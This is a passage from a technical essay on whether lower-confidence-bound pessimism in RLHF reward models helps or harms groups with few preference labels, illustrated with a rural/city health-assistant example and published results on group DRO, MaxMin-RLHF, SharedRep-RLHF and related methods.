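In hiring, members of the group with noisy scores are themselves candidates. A discount that is the same for every member still reduces the group's jobs and pay, because its members compete with people who face a smaller discount. In *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases*, Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) show how severe this effect can be when applicants compete for limited places. They multiply one group's scores by a factor between 0 and 1. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that group's share of the places approaches zero as the factor does.

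The developers are choosing between A and B, and rural residents supply evidence about both rather than competing for places. The discount in Aigner and Cain's model is the same at every test score, and a constant discount on one group's estimates cancels when A and B are compared by their sums over groups. The options are the candidates here, so the parallel with the minority applicant holds for B, whose main benefit is estimated from nine labels, but not for rural residents as a group.

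Scaling a group's estimates, unlike subtracting from them, has the same effect on a sum as reducing the group's weight. If the developers multiplied all rural estimates by 0.1 because they distrusted them, the rural lead for B would shrink from 0.30 to 0.03 and A would win. In this example, A wins whenever the multiplier is below one sixth.

### Options that nobody tries

The harm could last if developers get no new labels for the options they reject. Lower confidence bounds come from work on fixed datasets, where no new data arrive and rejecting an option therefore cannot affect later labels. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) covers only that setting and notes that collecting labels during training could improve coverage but would cost more. Many developers, however, train in rounds. In the process Li and colleagues describe, developers fit a reward, train the model, sample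 new pairs of answers from it and ask people to compare them. Even good answers then get few labels if the model seldom gives them.

Suppose the health service sets k = 3 and chooses A. In the next round it collects enough labels on A to halve both groups' standard errors, and none on B. Even if no estimate changes, A's score rises from 0.79 to 0.895 while B's stays at 0.74. A and B now tie at k = 1.85 instead of 2.5. A later team that relaxed k to 2 would still choose A, although B would have won at k = 2 in the first round. Three more rural labels on B in the first round would have let B win at k = 3, provided its estimate stayed at 0.70.

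Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, analyse this kind of trap in hiring. Firms hire one worker at a time, share records of how past hires performed and always take the candidate with the highest predicted skill. Two groups are equally skilled, but firms estimate the link between qualifications and skill separately for each. If early minority hires do badly by chance, firms may stop hiring from that group and never collect the data that would correct their mistake. When each vacancy attracts one candidate from each group, firms do correct it, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that they hire the minority candidate. But there is a substantial chance that no firm hires from the minority again if each vacancy attracts one minority candidate and slightly more majority candidates than the base-2 logarithm of the number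 of hires (about 20 for a million hires).

The firms in that model aren't pessimistic, since they use plain predictions. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. In its model, people choose in turn between two products after seeing all the earlier reviews. If the products are close in quality and each starts with N reviews, the chance that nobody ever chooses the better one is at least of order 1/√N, whether people go by average ratings or by LCBs. Replacing an LCB with a plain estimate therefore doesn't remove this risk.

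However, the theorem assumes that both products start with the same number of reviews, whereas rural residents have judged A about ten times as often as B. With plain estimates, the service gets stuck on A only if B's nine labels happen to be unfavourable, but a strong enough margin makes it get stuck even when they are favourable. If plain estimates lead the service to wrongly choose B, the new labels will reveal the mistake.

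Training against a reference policy weakens the trap. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every answer keeps at least e^(−1/β) of its reference probability. At β = 0.1, that minimum is only about 1/22,000 of the reference probability. The paper concludes that developers can learn efficiently from plain estimates, without a margin or a bonus, although its bound on the losses during learning grows as e^(1/β).

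The actual loss can be much smaller. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the reward is the average over the two groups. At β = 0.1, the trained model would give B 78% of the time without a margin and 44% of the time at k = 3, so B would continue to receive labels. At β = 0.01, a margin of k = 3 would reduce B's share to 8%.

In Komiyama and Noda's model, a firm must hire a worker to learn how good that worker is. The health service can show rural residents B's answers without adopting B, so it can escape the trap more easily. Komiyama and Noda propose paying firms to hire as if each candidate's skill were at the top of its plausible range, and ending the subsidy once there are enough data about the minority. The service could likewise spend its labelling budget on the answers about which rural preferences are least certain. It should do so soon, because badly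 served people may leave. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using a product that works less well for them. Rural patients who gave up on the assistant would supply no labels about either option.

### Whether caution protects the same people

Defenders of pessimism can answer that rural residents would suffer most if B were a mistake. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) warn in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that an over-optimistic system in healthcare might recommend treatments that look effective in limited data but are unproven or unsafe. If B's advice led patients to stay at home when they needed a clinic, those who live furthest from one would be in the most danger.

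This reply is weak given the numbers in the example. If we take the estimates at face value, assume that errors follow a bell curve and ignore the smaller errors in the other three values, there is about a 2% chance that B's true value to rural residents is below 0.40, which would make them worse off than under A. There is about a 5% chance that it is below 0.45, which would make the two groups together worse off. By choosing A, the service would give up an expected gain of 0.30 for rural residents to avoid those risks.

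The reply becomes much stronger if B was one of many candidates. Suppose the service tested 20 new versions, all truly worth 0.40 to rural residents, and estimated each with a standard error of 0.15. The highest of the 20 estimates would average 0.68, so an estimate of 0.70 could easily be due to chance. Choosing B would then make city residents worse off by 0.05 without helping rural residents. If some of the 20 were worse than A for rural residents, choosing B could harm them too.

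Aigner and Cain's first formula can allow for this without a margin. If new versions are typically worth 0.40 to rural residents, the best prediction for B is 0.40 + 0.30γ, where γ is the reliability of the estimate for B. B remains the better choice as long as γ is above one sixth. With a standard error of 0.15, that requires the true rural values of different versions to have a standard deviation of at least 0.07. A service that knew from experience how much its versions varied could make this correction directly, whereas a fixed k does not account for that variation.

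The cancellation limits how much pessimism can help rural residents, as well as how much it can harm them. If the rural standard error is 0.15 on both options, the utilitarian rule chooses B at every k, even if B's high estimate is due to chance alone. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) makes a similar point about recommendation lists, where lower bounds may not help if the estimates are poor everywhere. Lower bounds are more useful when the best options already have plenty of data. Theorems in favour of pessimism commonly assume that the data cover a good policy, which is the assumption most in doubt for a group with few labels.

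How much pessimism is justified also depends on whether the service can collect more data. Yin and colleagues recommend subtracting a margin from the reward estimate when no further data will arrive, and adding one when the system can explore. If the service must choose once from a fixed dataset and bad advice could injure people, it has reason to accept some loss of expected value for safety. If it can first ask a few dozen rural residents to compare the two versions, a high k would mean rejecting B because of uncertainty that a small survey could resolve.

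## The case that pessimism protects groups with few labels

Plain estimates tend to make a group with few labels look better served than it is. Suppose the health service compares 20 versions of its assistant, all truly worth 0.50 to both groups, using estimates with a standard error of 0.02 for city residents and 0.10 for rural residents. It picks the version with the highest average estimate across the two groups. On average, that version's estimates will be 0.51 for city residents and 0.68 for rural residents. Nearly all of the overstatement is in the rural figure, because the rural errors are larger and largely determine which version ranks first. Developers who saw these numbers would think the assistant suited rural patients unusually well and would work on other problems instead.

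Subtracting two standard errors gives 0.47 and 0.48, much closer to the truth. This correction is the starting point of the argument that pessimism protects groups with few labels. A lower bound removes the false reassurance, and a welfare rule that favours worse-off groups then directs effort towards the group whose bound is low. The margin did harm in the previous section because it mainly lowered the estimate for the option that rural residents preferred, but here it lowers the group's estimate whichever option the developers choose.

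### Overfitting to groups with little data

Cousins (2022) makes this argument in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem* about any planner who estimates each group's welfare from a sample. Researchers often understudy minority groups, so the planner has less data about them and is more likely to overfit, mistaking accidents of the sample for real features of the group. A model can then look fair in training but be systematically biased against those groups in use.

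The support for this claim is mathematical. If the planner compares H options with values between 0 and 1, and has n labels from a group on each, then with probability 1 − δ none of that group's estimates is wrong by more than

√( ln(2H/δ) / (2n) )

With 20 options and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.06 for 900 labels and 0.37 for 25. With one option, it would be 0.05 and 0.27, so a margin wide enough for one option is too narrow for the best of twenty. But the formula gives only an upper bound on the error, so a higher value allows for more overfitting but doesn't prove that any occurs.

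*To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) simulated three groups that made up 75%, 20% and 5% of the data. Separate models for the two smaller groups almost always did worse on new data than one model shared by all three groups, even though each separate model had to fit only one group. The smallest group did better with its own model only at the largest sample size, when it had about 1,600 examples.

Like Zhong and colleagues, Cousins proposes judging each option by the welfare calculated from the lower bound of each group's confidence interval. If every interval contains the group's true value, true welfare cannot be lower than this. In one of the paper's examples, one group has an estimated value of 4 ± 1 and another 9 ± 8. Going by the estimates alone, the first group is worse off and egalitarian welfare is 4. But the second group's value could be as low as 1, so the planner can guarantee only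 1. To raise that guarantee, the planner must serve the second group better or learn more about it, even though it appears better off.

Cousins argues that training on such bounds meets the needs of understudied groups better than training on plain estimates, but the paper's abstract recommends collecting enough data from each group. The bounds also show where another label would help most. Under the utilitarian rule with equal weights, the benefit of one more label from a group is roughly proportional to the group's margin divided by its number of labels. With 25 rural labels and 900 city labels, the rural group has six times the margin and 1/36 as many labels, so one more rural label tightens the bound on welfare about 216 times as much as one more city label.

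Under the egalitarian rule, whose labels are worth collecting depends on which group might be worst off. If two groups' true values are 1 and 10, further labels from the second group are useless once its error is below 9. When groups differ greatly, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) recommends collecting data more evenly than the welfare weights alone would imply, because uneven samples can produce a different balance between the groups from the one the planner intended.

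### A margin that helped small groups

The clearest evidence that a margin can help comes from image classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the training images showed waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, so the network could classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. To give such cases more weight, the researchers applied the egalitarian rule to losses, which measure how wrong the predictions are. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

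The network still did worse than expected on the smallest group. Its accuracy there was 15.4 percentage points lower on new images than on the training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. The training loss had given false reassurance about the 56 images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a margin:

adjusted loss of group g = training loss of group g + C/√n_g

Here n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that the researchers choose. Adding a margin to a loss has the same effect as subtracting one from a value, and C/√n_g shrinks as the group grows, as a standard error does. At C = 2, the margin is 0.27 for the smallest group and 0.03 for the largest, which has 3,498 images. Training therefore favours the smallest group over the largest until the smallest group's loss is 0.23 lower than the largest group's.

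| | Worst group, no margin | Worst group, with margin | Average, no margin | Average, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 84.6% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 93.7% |
| Celebrity photographs | 86.7% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% |

In the second test, the model classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 images, and the drop in accuracy on new images varied less between groups, so a margin had less to correct. In the bird test, average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, so accuracy must have fallen for larger groups as it improved for small ones. At C = 4, the correction was too large, helping small groups but hurting large ones.

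As Sagawa and colleagues point out, the margin cancels if training minimizes the average loss, just as an equal margin cancels under the utilitarian rule. This protection needs a rule that prioritizes the worst-off group.

Later work supports the finding but suggests the margin is less essential. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) used the same bird photographs with a related method, and found that C = 2 raised worst-group accuracy by 5.1% compared with no margin. It also warns that a high C can leave the model poorly fitted to the larger groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues used a cruder method, discarding images until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 224 bird photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, against 87.1% for group DRO without the margin. Across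 four datasets, group DRO was slightly ahead, at 80.5% to 78.8%, because of a large lead on one language task. When the groups are the same size, C/√n_g is the same for all of them, so discarding data also removes the imbalance that the margin corrects.

With 25 rural labels, the health service has few to spare for tuning C. Sagawa and colleagues could tune it because they had more labelled images on which to measure worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points.

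### A choice that the margin reverses

Suppose the service compares two more versions. Option C asks patients how far they live from a clinic before it gives advice, and option D gives advice immediately. The service has about 600 city labels and 25 rural labels for each option, so the standard errors are 0.02 for city patients and 0.10 for rural patients. The table shows the lower bounds, and the egalitarian rule compares the options by their lowest bound.

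| k | C: city | C: rural | C: lowest | D: city | D: rural | D: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

D wins on the plain estimates, but C overtakes it at k = 0.25 and stays ahead at every higher k, including k = 1. If the estimates are right, switching from D to C gives rural residents 0.08 more and city residents 0.15 less.

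The decision changes because a different group is worst off under each option. City residents are worst off under C, and the service has a precise estimate of their value, so at k = 1 the margin lowers C's score by only 0.02. Rural residents are worst off under D, and the margin lowers D's score by 0.10.

The welfare rule matters as much as the margin. The margins cancel under the utilitarian rule, which chooses D at every k. The Nash rule chooses C only above k = 2.8. Even the egalitarian rule does not protect rural residents if the margin falls mainly on the option they prefer. In the previous section's example, where they had judged option B only nine times, the egalitarian rule rejects B above k = 3.

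Even somebody who cares only about the worse-off group might prefer D to C. If we take the estimates at face value and assume that errors follow a bell curve, the worse-off group can expect 0.515 under D and 0.491 under C. A developer who is averse to inequality but neutral about uncertainty would therefore choose D.

The case for C is much stronger if the service found D by searching for a version with a high score. Even with just two versions that are equally good for rural residents, picking the one that looks better overstates its value by 0.056 on average, and D's lead is only 0.02. A similar overstatement of C's rural value would matter less, because C's score depends mainly on the city residents.

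### Guarantees stated as a floor

Some designers use a lower bound to check whether a minimum standard is met, rather than to rank options. Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, do this for recommender systems in which a fast first stage picks candidates from a huge catalogue and a slower second stage chooses among them. For example, if the first stage admits too few relevant products from small businesses, the second stage cannot add more.

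Their method sets a target number of relevant items for each group of items. It then admits the group's highest-scoring items until the lower bound on the expected number of relevant ones reaches the target. Suppose the target is three and about one item in five seems relevant. Without allowing for uncertainty, the system would admit 15 items from each group. If the lower bound is 5% below the estimate for a group with plenty of data and 25% below it for a group with little, the system must admit 16 items from the first and 20 from the second, so the second group gets more places because it has less data.

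Wang and Joachims tested the method on search data with 30,000 queries, treating pages with no recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group. A version that used plain estimates missed its target more often for that group than for the other group, especially when there was little user feedback. The versions with lower bounds consistently met both targets, but they produced longer candidate lists when data were scarce.

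The health service could set a floor for each group's approval. At k = 1, a floor of 0.45 allows C but rules out D, whose rural bound is 0.42. A floor of 0.40 allows both, so the service can choose D for its higher total. City residents therefore give something up only when the service cannot otherwise guarantee the minimum. At k = 2, neither option meets a floor of 0.45, so the service would have to collect more rural labels, find another option or lower the floor.

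The comparison with recommendations is imperfect because Wang and Joachims protect groups of items, not groups of raters. Their system can also admit five extra items from one group without removing any from another, and the main drawback is that the second stage runs more slowly. The health service has only one assistant, so a guarantee for rural residents can make city residents worse off.

### Whether ignorance should earn priority

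Critics can object that rural residents get the option they prefer between C and D only because few of them have answered the survey. If they had supplied 600 labels on each option and the estimates had stayed the same, D would win at k = 1. Providing the labels would have left them 0.08 worse off, so a group that understood the rule might prefer not to answer.

One reply is that the priority is temporary and gives those who can end it a reason to do so. With about 130 more rural labels on D, the rural standard error would fall to 0.04 and D would tie with C at k = 1, provided its estimate stayed at 0.52. City residents would gain 0.15 from D, so the service has good reason to pay for those labels. Wang and Joachims similarly argue that slower recommendations give a company an incentive to collect better data on the groups it knows least about. This is an advantage over the case in the previous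 section, where missing data harmed rural residents, who had no control over the labelling budget.

A philosophical defence of pessimism draws on John Rawls, who argued that people should judge a society as if they did not know what place they would have in it. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2024) presents this as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then puts that player in the worst position in it. The designer's best strategy is to make the worst position as good as possible, which is the egalitarian rule. If the opponent may also set each group's value anywhere within its confidence interval, the best strategy is to maximize the lowest of the groups' lower bounds, so the same caution also gives priority to the group with few labels.

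But Cousins stresses that robustness differs from fairness, and that the egalitarian rule also follows from axioms about fairness alone. Someone who accepts the rule for those reasons is not committed to the margin. Robert Nozick objected that Rawls's reasoning was too averse to risk, and Cousins responds by limiting how much weight the opponent can put on any one group. In the choice between C and D at k = 1, C wins only if the opponent can put more than 68% of the weight on the worse-off group.

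The more damaging objection is that a rule of this kind concentrates training on groups with noisy labels. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested group DRO on small artificial problems. One problem had two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, and they randomly flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the larger groups. No model could predict the flips, so the noisy group always had the highest loss and group DRO trained only on that group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a method that favours whichever group's examples most reduce the average loss across all groups. The egalitarian rule caused this failure without any margin, and adding C/√n_g would have shifted weight towards the small, clean group.

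In another problem, a margin would probably have made things worse. Two groups had 499 examples each and the third had two. The correct classification rule differed between the groups, and the best compromise was the rule that suited the middle group. Group DRO gave half its training weight to the group with two examples, and its worst-group loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the alternative. A margin of C/√n_g would be about 16 times as large for that group as for the others, which would push still more weight onto two examples that may not have been typical.

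The health service faces a version of this problem. The margin gives the developers a reason to worry about rural residents, but they must rely on the same few labels to work out what those residents want. For rural residents, C's estimated reward is 0.08 higher than D's, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.14. If we again take the estimates at face value, there is a 29% chance that rural residents prefer D. In that case, choosing C to protect them would make both groups worse off.

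## The case for better estimates instead of a different penalty

The 29% chance that rural residents prefer D is the same at every k. A margin changes what the developers do with the rural labels but adds no information. If the estimates stayed the same, collecting 100 rural labels on each option instead of 25 would cut the chance of a mistake to 13%, and about 210 would cut it to 5%.

People who take the third position therefore put shared learning and further labels ahead of the choice of k.

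### Where separate rewards fall short

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a pooled reward model on the simulated choices of two groups with different tastes, to measure how badly it could fail a minority. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, that figure fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

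Their method fits a separate reward for each group. Each training step then targets the group with the lowest estimated value, as in group DRO without its margin. In a small test, 80% of the preference data came from a group that liked positive film reviews and 20% from a group that liked short ones. Training with the pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while their method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

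A 20% minority is not especially short of labels, and in the larger tests the two groups had equal numbers of raters. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities, the minority's score fell with its share of the labels, and it came close to the majority's only at a share of about 20%. At smaller shares, the egalitarian rule relied on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted, as it did in the choice between C and D.

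The 20% figure applies to that experiment and is not a general threshold, since 5% of a million labels may be enough to measure a group well. The rural residents have too few labels both as a share of the total and in absolute number.

### Learning what the groups share

A reward model describes each answer by a long list of numbers taken from a language model. In the simplest version, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. GPT-2, the small language model in the film-review test, produces 768 numbers, so a separate rural reward would have to learn 768 weights from 25 labels. Mukherjee and colleagues instead assume that group g's weights have the form

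θ_g = B·w_g

B is a table with K columns, shared by all groups. Each column represents a trait that people may care about, such as brevity, and w_g records how much group g cares about each one. Everyone's labels help estimate B, so only the K numbers in w_g have to be estimated from the rural labels alone. K was 2 for film reviews and 16 in a second test on school mathematics.

The paper also claims that every group's error bound shrinks with the total number of labels. That cannot be true in general, because a group with no labels would get the same bound as the others even though there would be no data to estimate its w_g from. The proof reaches this result by treating the groups' separate errors as a single error. It is plausible, however, that plentiful city labels can identify the traits, which leaves less to estimate from the rural labels.

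Formulas generated all the preferences in the tests. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% of the weight to a positive tone and 30% to brevity. For mathematics, both groups gave 20% of the weight to correct answers. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gave it to explanations that use guiding questions.

A win rate in the table is how often a model's answer suited the group better than the answer of a model trained on the true rewards. "Separate" refers to MaxMin-RLHF and "shared" to SharedRep-RLHF.

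| Test and minority share | Minority, separate | Minority, shared | Majority, separate | Majority, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| Films, 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 34.3% | 15.4% |
| Films, 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| Films, 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| Mathematics, 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Mathematics, 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
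| Mathematics, 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| Mathematics, 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| Mathematics, 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% | 3.2% | 8.2% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" is the rise of 20 percentage points for a 5% minority in mathematics. The majority's win rate fell by 21 points in the same test. An egalitarian would still prefer the shared version, because under separate rewards the minority's average score was 0.14, against 0.69 for the majority, and sharing raised the minority's score to 0.29.

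In the film test, average scores improved for both groups at every share. At 1%, the minority's rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the majority's from 0.45 to 0.69. A group's average can rise while its win rate falls, because the win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss. In mathematics, sharing raised the minority's score at shares of 10% or less but lowered it at 15% and 20%, as one would expect if borrowing helps only while a group's own labels are scarce. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, though, because the results are erratic. Under separate rewards, for example, the minority's win rate in mathematics was four times as high at a 1% share as at 5%.

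In a third test, on general conversation, the minority was already the better-off group. Sharing raised the minority's win rate by only one or two points. With a 1% minority, sharing also lowered the majority's average score from −0.12 to −0.33.

SharedRep-RLHF keeps pessimism by subtracting an uncertainty term, which Mukherjee and colleagues compute from everyone's labels and which is the same for every group. The term therefore cannot lower rural residents' scores relative to city residents', but it can still lower the scores of answers unlike those that raters have compared.

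### What borrowing costs

The simplest way to borrow information is shrinkage, which pulls a group's estimate towards the pooled one, much as Aigner and Cain's employers pull a test score towards the group average:

shrunk estimate = c × own estimate + (1 − c) × pooled estimate, with c = n/(n + m)

Here n is the group's number of labels, and m sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward the pooled value. The best m is the variance of a single label divided by the variance of the groups' true values around the pooled value. For approval rates near one half, m = 75 is right if the groups' true rates typically differ from the pooled rate by about 0.06.

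With m = 75, the 900 city labels get a weight of 0.92 and the 25 rural labels a weight of 0.25. If the rural estimate for an answer is 0.9 and the pooled estimate is 0.5, the shrunk estimate is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. An LCB with k = 2 would lower the rural estimate only to 0.78.

Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. If the rural estimate were 0.1, it would become 0.4. Uncertainty now moves the estimate towards the majority's instead of always lowering it, because 97% of the pooled labels come from the city.

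This pull can change which answer the developers think rural residents prefer. Suppose a second answer has a rural estimate of 0.6 and a pooled estimate of 0.7, so its shrunk estimate is 0.675. The developers would conclude that rural residents prefer the second answer, although the first answer's rural estimate is 0.30 higher. The first answer's LCB would still be well above the second's, at 0.78 to 0.40.

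Shrinkage improves an estimate only if the group's true value is close enough to the pooled value. For approval rates near one half, 25 labels and m = 75, it reduces the typical error if the true rural value is within about 0.13 of the pooled value, and increases it otherwise. Borrowing therefore works worst when the groups differ most, which is when the rural labels matter most.

Developers can catch the extreme cases. If m = 75 were right, a gap as large as 0.4 between the rural and pooled estimates would occur in only about one in 2,000 answers, so such a gap is a reason to weaken the pull for that answer. A gap of 0.2 is much weaker evidence, because one that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

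SharedRep-RLHF leaves more room for disagreement because rural residents can weight the shared traits differently. But city labels largely determine what those traits are. If only rural residents care about avoiding a long trip to a clinic, a model with few columns may leave that trait out, and then no choice of w_g can account for it. In the film test, K = 32 gave the minority its highest average score, but Mukherjee and colleagues used K = 2 for their main results because it balanced the two groups better and produced the highest win rates.

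### Training on everyone, then on each group

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on everyone's choices, then continue training a separate copy on each minority's choices alone. Finally, they train one model to imitate the version that matches each rater's group, while still fitting the recorded choices. This final model predicts a person's preferences from their identity and past choices, so it does not need a group label.

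The minorities in these tests are people with unusual preferences. They make up 15% of users in the first dataset, Personal-LLM. The second, DSP, has three minority groups, each with 5% of users. The table shows how often each model predicted people's choices correctly.

| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
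| Personalised, trained on everyone | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Then on minority choices only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Personalised, extra weight on minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The minority specialists show how much useful information joint training missed, but they perform poorly for the majority. PAFO keeps 29% of the specialists' gain on the first dataset and 37% on the second, without doing worse for the majority. On each dataset, it scores less than two points higher for the minority than simply giving minorities extra weight. The largest improvement over the pooled reward comes from giving the model information about whose choice it is predicting.

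The health service could use such a model to estimate what each patient wants, but its welfare rule would still have to handle any remaining errors.

### Whom to ask next

Developers with money for more labels have to decide whose preferences to ask about. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses an AI model to guess people's choices from their profiles and can afford to replace only some of the guesses with real answers. They score each person's data as one minus the average squared error of the guesses, with real answers counting as zero error. They apply an isoelastic welfare function to these scores, so a person is "worse off" here when the data represent them less accurately.

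The benefit of asking person i about comparison j is roughly proportional to

s_ij × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(α − 1)

U_i is the person's current score, w_i is a weight the developer chooses, and s_ij is the expected squared error of the guess. The exponent α measures inequality aversion, as before. The method selects the question with the largest benefit, updates that person's score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this finds the best set of questions for the welfare they estimate.

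Since the true error is unknown before anyone answers, the method estimates s_ij by comparing the first model's prediction with the average prediction of three others. Suppose the first model gives a 90% chance that a patient prefers an answer, and the others average 30%. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If all the models give 90%, the expected squared error is 0.09. The method therefore favours questions on which the first model is confident and the others disagree with it.

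In tests on four collections of invented people, the researchers doubled the weight of a random tenth of them, set α to −5 and collected true answers to 20% of the comparisons. A language model trained on the results closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predicting preferences between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on true answers. With the same weights and α, choosing the comparisons the first model was least sure about closed 40% to 49% of the gap.

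Inequality aversion contributed little. With equal weights, changing α from 1 to −5 improved the data of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. In the collection of African profiles, this tenth started with an average score of 0.77, compared with 0.82 for everyone. At those scores, even α = −5 gives the worse-represented people only about 26% more weight. Finding the wrong guesses mattered much more than inequality aversion, which supports measuring first.

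But this way of finding errors could fail for the people whose preferences AI models predict least accurately. If every model gives a 90% chance that a rural patient prefers an answer and the true chance is 10%, the estimated error is 0.09 and the real error is 0.73. The developer would then be unlikely to ask the patient which answer they prefer.

### Trying uncertain options

If the service can keep collecting feedback, it can follow Yin and colleagues' advice to choose the option with the highest upper bound, û + k·s. In the earlier example, B trailed A by 0.05 on the lower bounds at k = 3. B would lead by 0.55 on the upper bounds, so the service would try B and collect the missing rural labels.

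That experiment harms the people who receive a bad option, and other people's data affect who receives one. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a navigation system that learns travel times over two bridges. Majority drivers, 95% of the total, can reach only the top bridge. Most minority drivers can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them can use either.

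If everyone uses the system, it soon has far more data on the top bridge, so an optimistic system sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If only the minority uses it, it has more data on the bottom bridge and sends those drivers over the top. The majority's data therefore hurt the drivers who have a choice if the top bridge is faster and help them if the bottom bridge is faster. A pessimistic system would tend to have the opposite effect in each case, because it favours the bridge with more data.

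Both groups want a quick journey, so conflicting preferences do not cause the harm. A better algorithm cannot always prevent it either. In the example, the bridges differ so little, by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a million drivers, that no system can reliably tell in time which is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always do as well for the minority as the better of two optimistic systems, one that learns from everyone and one that learns only from the minority.

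The harm almost disappears when the available options vary enough from person to person. A system that updates its estimates in batches and always picks the option with the highest plain estimate then does nearly as well for the minority as any algorithm could, with or without the majority's data. The health service therefore has a reason to show both groups many styles of answer, since city residents who only compare answers like A's provide little information about B.

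### Deciding before the labels arrive

Defenders of a margin can reply that developers often have to choose before they can collect more labels. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves describe training on a fixed dataset as the preferred approach when raters are not readily available. The health service would need about 370 more rural labels to reduce the risk of misjudging the rural preference between C and D to 5%, and patients may need an assistant before those labels are collected. Trying uncertain medical advice on patients is also riskier than sending a few drivers over a slower bridge.

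Better estimation makes the choice of k less important in such cases. If m = 75 is right, shrinkage halves the uncertainty in a rural approval rate near one half, from 0.10 to 0.05. At k = 2, the margin falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but the developers still have to decide whether to subtract it.

If m is wrong, combining the two methods can be worse than using a margin alone, because developers would penalise an answer twice for the same shortage of labels. For the answer with a rural estimate of 0.9, shrinkage would lower the estimate to 0.6, and the smaller margin would then lower it to 0.50, compared with 0.78 under the ordinary LCB.

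## Which options the penalty falls on in offline learning

In offline learning, developers must choose using a fixed dataset, before more labels arrive. A penalty for uncertainty can lead them to reject bad options that looked good by chance or good options that hardly anyone has tested. The result depends on which options the data cover and what the developers compare each option against.

### What pessimism guarantees

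In offline pessimism, developers first estimate the value of every option. They then build a confidence set of all the values that the labels leave plausible. For each option, they find the lowest value in that set, and they choose the option whose lowest value is highest. If the set is a simple range around each estimate, an option's lowest value is its lower confidence bound.

Suppose every true value lies within k standard errors of its estimate. Write a* for the truly best option and â for the one the developers choose. Then

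u(â) ≥ LCB(â) ≥ LCB(a*) ≥ u(a*) − 2k·s(a*)

No option's true value lies below its lower bound, so u(â) ≥ LCB(â). The developers chose the option with the highest bound, so LCB(â) ≥ LCB(a*). The estimate for a* is at most k·s(a*) below its true value, and the bound is k·s(a*) below the estimate, so LCB(a*) ≥ u(a*) − 2k·s(a*).

The chosen option's true reward is therefore at most 2k·s(a*) below the best option's, however poor the data on the other options. Keeping this gap small requires informative data about only one policy, the best one, a condition researchers call single-policy coverage. Choosing by plain estimates has no such guarantee, because a badly measured option can be chosen when its reward is overestimated. Zhong and colleagues prove their guarantee with the same three steps.

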